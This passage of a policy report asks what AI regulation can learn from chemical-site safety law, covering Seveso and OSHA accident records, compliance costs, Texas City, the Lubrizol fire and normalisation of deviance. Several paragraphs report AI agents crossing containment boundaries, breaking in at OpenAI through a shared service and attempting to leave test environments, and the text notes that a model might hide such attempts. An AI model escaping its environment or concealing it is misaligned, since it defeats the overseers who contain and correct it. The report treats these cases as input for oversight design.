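Nuclear law deals with the second limit by combining liability with licensing. According to Hatz, nuclear regimes often direct all claims to the operator, cap its liability and require insurance or a government guarantee. An AI law could likewise require developers to insure against harm to outsiders. Insurers would have their own reasons to inspect, though they would have to set premiums with almost no record of past losses.

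## What the record of chemical site regulation shows

The case for copying Seveso or OSHA's process safety standard depends partly on whether these laws prevent accidents. Europe has had such a law since 1982 and the United States since 1992. There is fairly good evidence that the laws change what companies do, but still little evidence that they reduce the number of accidents.

### Europe's accident figures

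The latest official account is the European Commission's *The Implementation and Efficient Functioning of Directive 2012/18/EU* (2025), which covers 2019 to 2022 and relies mainly on reports from the 27 member states. In 2022 the directive covered 11,059 establishments, about 2 per cent more than in the same countries in 2018. Of these, 43 per cent were in the upper tier.

Authorities inspected 65 per cent of upper-tier sites at least once a year, down from 69 per cent in the previous four years, and scheduled inspections of the others based on an appraisal of their hazards. They inspected 86 per cent of lower-tier sites at least every three years, up from 65 per cent. About external emergency plans, countries reported that 21 per cent had gone untested for three years, and mostly blamed the pandemic. Nine countries shut down a total of 67 establishments because safety measures were seriously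 deficient. The other 18 reported no closures for this reason, which could mean that their sites were safe or that officials were reluctant to close them.

Of the 87 events, 62 met the directive's criteria for a major accident, or between 15 and 16 a year. The European Commission put the average at under 22 major accidents a year when it announced these results, but that figure also includes 24 near misses and one unclassified event.

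| | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Major accidents | 16 | 16 | 24 | 6 |
| Near misses | 9 | 7 | 5 | 3 |
| Deaths, according to the Commission's chart | 2 | 7 | 0 | 15 |

The drop in accidents in 2022 is probably not real, because countries take between six months and two years to publish an accident report and the Commission's database leaves out cases still under investigation. The death toll is also uncertain. The Commission's text gives 40 deaths, but its chart adds up to 24. The chart shows no deaths in 2021, although an explosion at a waste-treatment site in Leverkusen, Germany, killed seven people that July.

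The Commission concludes that the directive "significantly contributes to achieving a low frequency of major accidents". The frequency is low, at roughly one major accident a year for every 700 sites. But the Commission didn't compare covered sites with similar uncovered ones, so its figures can't show how much the directive contributed.

Seveso III itself is more cautious. Its third recital, reproduced on EU Monitor, credits the previous directive with making accidents less likely and less severe, but also mentions a review which found that their rate had "remained stable". Both could be true. According to an earlier Commission report, also on EU Monitor, major accidents stayed at around 30 a year while the directive covered more and more sites, so the rate per site may have fallen. This is weak evidence that the directive made sites safer, however, because many sites came under it only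 when lawmakers lowered its thresholds, and those sites were probably less dangerous to begin with.

Other changes also affect the count. The United Kingdom, which had the fourth-largest number of sites, left the EU. The definition of an establishment changed around 2000, and the classification of dangerous substances changed with Seveso III. In 2022, high energy prices led many European chemical plants to cut production, which gave them fewer chances to fail.

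Accident counts this small also vary by chance. If accidents happen independently and a typical year has 16, the count will fall between 9 and 24 in about 19 years out of 20. The number of major accidents in the database doubled from 2009 to 2010, according to the Joint Research Centre's *The EU Seveso Directive*. Four years of figures therefore aren't enough to reliably distinguish a law that prevents a quarter of accidents from one that prevents none.

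### Studies of the laws' effects

HSE, the British regulator, studied sites newly covered by COMAH and two comparison groups. The study, *Safety report regime*, used 43 interviews and a questionnaire sent to 303 establishments, half of which replied. Ninety per cent had changed how they managed major hazards because of COMAH, and 55 per cent said that without it the changes would not have happened or would have taken much longer.

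This is the best evidence that safety reports affect behaviour, though it depends on managers' guesses about what they would otherwise have done. HSE also found that writing a report could delay safety improvements. Such delays would be more serious at an AI company, where a model may be obsolete within months.

Brightmine's *COMAH Regulations leave accident rates undisturbed* reports that, a year after Britain's Control of Major Accident Hazards (COMAH) regulations came into force, the Health and Safety Executive acknowledged that they seemed to have had no significant effect on serious accidents, but expected a significant effect in the medium term. A year is too short to judge regulations meant to prevent rare events.

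The Commission paid for a broader survey of the second Seveso directive. For *F-SEVESO Study of the effectiveness of the Seveso II Directive* (2008), Salvi, Jovanovic and colleagues collected 156 questionnaires from companies, authorities and others, and carried out 23 interviews. Among industry respondents, 89 per cent thought the directive made sites noticeably safer than those it didn't cover. This approval is striking because industry pays for compliance, but the respondents volunteered to take part, and firms with poor safety records were probably less keen to reply. The sample also leaned towards large firms, with about two-thirds of the operators belonging to multinational companies.

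Only five interviewees gave a view on whether the directive had reduced accidents. Three thought it had and two doubted it. One of the doubters, a Hungarian operator, said his safety measures were in place before 2004, the year Hungary joined the EU. Several industry representatives said cost, competitiveness and the company's image did more for safety than the directive.

*Assessing the Accuracy of OSHA's Projections of the Benefits of New Safety Standards* (Seong and Mendeloff, 2004) compared the US regulator's forecasts for six standards with fatality records. OSHA had estimated that accidents of the kind its process safety standard addressed killed 330 workers a year, and predicted that full compliance would prevent 132 of these deaths a year at first and 264 a year after five years. For process safety and two of the other standards, Seong and Mendeloff could also use states that had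 already adopted similar rules as a comparison group.

A study of six OSHA standards found that the agency appeared to have overestimated the deaths each would prevent. The study had too few years of data for statistical tests, so although it is good evidence that the forecasts were too optimistic, it doesn't give a precise effect for any standard. It also shows that a simple before-and-after comparison can mislead. Electrical deaths in the industries covered by another OSHA rule fell by 48 per cent between the late 1980s and the late 1990s. But one steep drop came before the rule took effect in December 1990, and further drops came only after 1994.

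The same caution applies to a more favourable review by the insurance consultants J&H Marsh & McLennan. According to EHS Today's *Process Safety*, the firm reported a sharp fall in large property losses at oil and chemical plants from 1992 to 1996, and thought process safety programmes had "very likely contributed". But American employers had until May 1997 to finish their first hazard analyses, so much of the fall came before the standard was fully in effect.

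The EPA's programme requires each covered site to report its accidents over the previous five years. Uncovered sites don't report theirs to the programme, so its data can show a trend but not what caused it. In Europe, five years after Seveso III was adopted, the consultancy Amec Foster Wheeler (2017) was still doing "initial groundwork" for a future evaluation of it.

These laws probably prevent some accidents, since they lead companies to make changes that engineers have good reason to think are useful. Nobody appears to have a convincing estimate of how many accidents they prevent. Lawmakers who want to copy them for AI should present the approach as a reasonable bet.

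### What compliance costs

In the 2008 survey, the average cost of a Seveso safety report was between €20,000 and €50,000. Most companies with an estimate put the work at less than ten person-months, though one industry association cited up to 50. The equipment and staff that a report shows to be necessary probably cost more than the report itself. Of the industry respondents, 71 per cent had no estimate of the cost of that equipment and staff, and 91 per cent had no estimate of the benefits. HSE judged the value for money of COMAH to be "finely balanced".

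OSHA expected its standard to cost American industry $888.7 million a year for the first five years and $405.8 million a year for the next five. Based on the number of deaths OSHA forecast the standard would prevent, the cost per death prevented would be about $6.7 million in the first period and $1.5 million in the second. If the standard prevented only a quarter as many deaths, those figures would be about $27 million and $6 million. These estimates exclude injuries, destroyed plants and harm to neighbours, any of which could change whether the standard was worth its cost.

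Small firms bear about a tenth of the costs, according to OSHA's *Supporting Statement for the Information Collection Requirements* (2026). OSHA suggests that they could order smaller deliveries more often to stay below the threshold. This limits the worst accident the site could have, but the extra deliveries may offset some of that gain because they put more lorries on the road and require more unloading, when leaks are common.

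### Texas City

OSHA's process safety management standard had covered BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, for more than a decade when a cloud of hydrocarbon vapour spread across the site on 23 March 2005. No alarm sounded, and the cloud exploded after reaching an idling truck. The blast killed 15 people and seriously injured 180, according to ISHN's *OSHA process safety management of highly hazardous chemicals*.

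In its 2007 final report, the US Chemical Safety Board traced the explosion to the restart of a processing unit. Operators filled a tall tower for hours while a faulty instrument showed the liquid level falling. The liquid overflowed through relief valves into an old drum whose stack opened directly into the air. All 15 people killed were contractors in or near trailers that BP had placed close to the unit, and nobody had told them that a restart was under way.

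There had been plenty of warning. The same stack had released flammable material in eight serious incidents since 1994, and high liquid levels were common when the tower started up. In 1992 OSHA had called a similar stack at the refinery unsafe, but it dropped the charge in a settlement. A duty to keep records on site is weak if inspectors rarely read them, and the investigators found that federal OSHA had carried out only nine comprehensive process safety inspections in its targeted industries between 1995 and 2005, none of them at a refinery.

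A separate panel under the former secretary of state James Baker concluded that BP's management had mistakenly taken its low rate of personal injuries as a sign that its processes were safe. Slips and falls happen often enough to count, but a low rate of them is little evidence of how likely an explosion is. An AI developer could make the same mistake by pointing to its public chatbot's low rate of harmful answers. That rate provides almost no evidence about whether agents with access to the company's code will stay within their limits.

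OSHA's standard already required companies to investigate releases like those from the stack at Texas City, but BP didn't treat them as warnings. A near-miss rule might likewise have changed little at OpenAI unless an inspector checked that the company followed it.

### The Lubrizol fire in Rouen

Shortly before three in the morning on 26 September 2019, a fire broke out at a Lubrizol plant in Rouen, France, that made lubricant additives. It spread to a neighbouring warehouse run by Normandie Logistique, and some 9,500 tonnes of products burned at the two sites. Nobody died, but a plume of black smoke more than 20 kilometres long passed over the city, and the authorities stopped farmers in more than 100 municipalities from selling their produce.

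Lubrizol was an upper-tier Seveso site, and inspectors had visited it nearly 40 times since 2013, so lack of attention doesn't explain the fire. The inventory was a more obvious weakness. Residents wanted to know what they were breathing, but the authorities took five days to publish a list of what had burned at Lubrizol, and longer to publish one for the warehouse. A list of products also doesn't show what they form when they burn together, which mattered most to people under the smoke.

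The warehouse held some of Lubrizol's goods but was not a Seveso site. The authorities later concluded that it had been operating under a lighter category of French law than its stock required. A hazard inventory that covers only one operator's site can therefore miss that operator's material next door. For an AI developer, the equivalent would be a copy of its model's weights on the machines of a supplier, such as a company that runs its safety tests.

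A French Senate inquiry in 2020 criticised the state as well as the company. Across France, inspections of industrial sites had fallen from roughly 30,000 in 2006 to 18,000 in 2018. The government then promised 50 per cent more inspections and set up a separate office to investigate industrial accidents. New rules required operators to keep an up-to-date stock list that emergency services can use at any hour, and to identify the substances that a large fire could produce.

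AI developers would need a similar live list, stored where staff could reach it even if they had to shut down the company's network. An annual summary would have been little help to Hugging Face during an attack.

### Reactive chemicals and the limits of a list

In April 1995 an explosion at Napp Technologies in Lodi, New Jersey, killed five workers. They had been mixing several chemicals when water leaked in and set off a runaway reaction. According to EHS Today, OSHA's process safety standard did not apply because the chemicals were not on the agency's list. A trade union official told the magazine that it was hard to say which combinations companies should look at.

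The Chemical Safety Board later studied 167 serious accidents between 1980 and 2001 that involved uncontrolled chemical reactions and killed 108 people. In more than half of them, neither OSHA's standard nor the EPA's rule covered the chemicals, yet over 90 per cent of the accidents involved dangers already described in the published literature. The rules list substances individually, but reactivity depends on what a substance is mixed with, at what temperature and in what quantity.

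In 2002 the board recommended that OSHA use objective criteria, such as the heat a mixture can release and the record of past accidents, to decide which reactive hazards its standard covers. OSHA hasn't done so, and the standard still covers toxic and reactive chemicals only if they are listed, as OSHA's *Process Safety Management Rulemaking* explains. New Jersey amended its law in 2003 to cover certain reactive mixtures based on the chemical groups they contain and the heat of the reaction.

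A list of dangerous AI abilities would probably have the same gap. The OpenAI break-in combined elements that each looked fairly ordinary, such as persistent agents and a shared software service, and probably no list would have included the combination. Testing connected models together would catch some cases, but only if someone notices that the models are connected.

The board's approach suggests that, besides the models on a list, the law could cover any system whose agents had already crossed a boundary meant to contain them, whatever their test scores. OpenAI's training environments would have qualified on 26 May. Such a rule would apply only after something had gone wrong, so it could supplement a list but not replace it.

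### How organisations drift towards an accident

Texas City is an example of what the sociologist Diane Vaughan called the normalisation of deviance, in which an organisation breaks a safety rule, nothing terrible happens, and the breach gradually becomes normal practice. Vaughan developed the idea by studying the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986. Engineers had seen damage to the booster rocket seals on earlier flights, and each safe return made it seem more acceptable.

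In *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026) apply the idea to frontier developers. They draw four causes of drift from the *Challenger* disaster, the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes. Pressure to produce shifts the burden of proof onto whoever wants to wait. People take past success as evidence of safety. Division of labour keeps warnings from people who could act on them, and outside overseers come to depend on the organisation they oversee.

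The point about warnings fits OpenAI's handling of its message board, but the argument about oversight fits less well. Barkett and colleagues call weakened oversight perhaps the most advanced of the four in AI, but AI developers have never had an independent regulator to weaken. The 737 MAX is more useful as a warning about arrangements now beginning. Boeing employees did much of the certification work on behalf of the aviation regulator, and Boeing managers overruled the company's engineers. Assessors who work inside an AI company for years, at its invitation, could become similarly accommodating.

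Barkett and colleagues acknowledge that their cases show how drift happens but not how often it ends in disaster, because they chose organisations that had failed. They also acknowledge that their evidence about AI companies, such as departures of safety researchers and revised safety policies, could equally come from companies that are learning. They propose looking at what prompts each policy revision. A company that loosens its policy after a rival's release is probably drifting, while one that changes it after new safety evidence is probably learning. Outsiders could do this now, because the policies and their earlier versions are public.

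They warn against any arrangement that lets a company proceed unless someone else finds evidence of failure. This is a difficulty for laws like Seveso, because a system in which developers notify an authority and continue unless it objects also lets companies proceed by default. Seveso reduces the problem by letting the authority demand proof of safety at any time, but an overworked authority may never ask. This strengthens the case for requiring permission before the few steps that are hard to undo.

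*Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) covers similar topics, with more examples from outside engineering. In one of them, a stress test at Silicon Valley Bank showed that a rise in interest rates could badly damage the bank. The bank responded by changing the assumptions in its risk model, and about two and a half years later rising rates contributed to its collapse. An AI developer would be doing much the same if it raised a danger threshold when a model was about to cross it.

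Kroll and colleagues doubt that more documents alone would help. They argue that companies can treat paperwork as a ritual that protects them from criticism, and that a large volume of irrelevant documents can be worse than none. Their argument extends the Nimrod inquiry's criticism of safety cases to the audits and model documentation that AI companies already publish.

The most practical precedent for a limit on failures comes from the technology industry. Teams that run large internet services often set an "error budget", a permitted amount of failure over a period. When a service uses up its budget, the team holds back new features until the service is reliable again. Managers can override the rule, but they have agreed to it in advance and must explain any override. An AI developer could set a similar budget for agents' attempts to leave their test environments, and pause the tests when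 the attempts exceed it.

Kroll and colleagues recognise a flaw in the comparison. Reliability engineers accept a certain amount of failure, whereas safety engineers try to avoid some losses altogether. A budget therefore suits attempts that the barriers stop, but a developer shouldn't have one for break-ins at other companies.

They also reject the idea of AI as a disaster in itself, and think attention to hypothetical future systems distracts from how real ones fail. The July break-in makes that position harder to defend, since agents did things nobody had asked them to do. But the broader argument still holds, because the agents' success depended on how the company had connected, supervised and tested them.

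### Lessons that need decades of accidents

Some parts of chemical regulation work only because the industry has a long record. Engineers can set safety distances because they have measured how past fires and gas clouds spread. Inspectors can visit some sites less often because they have a reasonable idea of which ones are dangerous.

An AI law would also be harder to evaluate than Seveso, which covers more than 11,000 sites. Suppose that a handful of developers had five serious incidents a year in total, and that a new law halved that number. By a standard statistical calculation, officials would need about nine years of records from before the law and nine from after it to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the change. The models would be very different from those the law was written for long before then.

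Other lessons can be drawn without accident statistics. Texas City's managers didn't need them to know that flammable vapour had escaped from the stack eight times, nor did France need them to decide that firefighters should have a current stock list. These lessons are about whether people find out what is happening, whether they tell someone with the power to act, and whether an outsider checks.

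AI developers could also collect some evidence much faster than chemical companies can. A large plant may have only a few serious near misses in a year, while Anthropic could search all its hacking tests for break-ins within weeks. If developers recorded every attempt to leave a closed environment, they might soon have enough cases to see which barriers stop the most attempts. They would have to repeat this for each new model, and a model that hid its attempts would look safer than it was.
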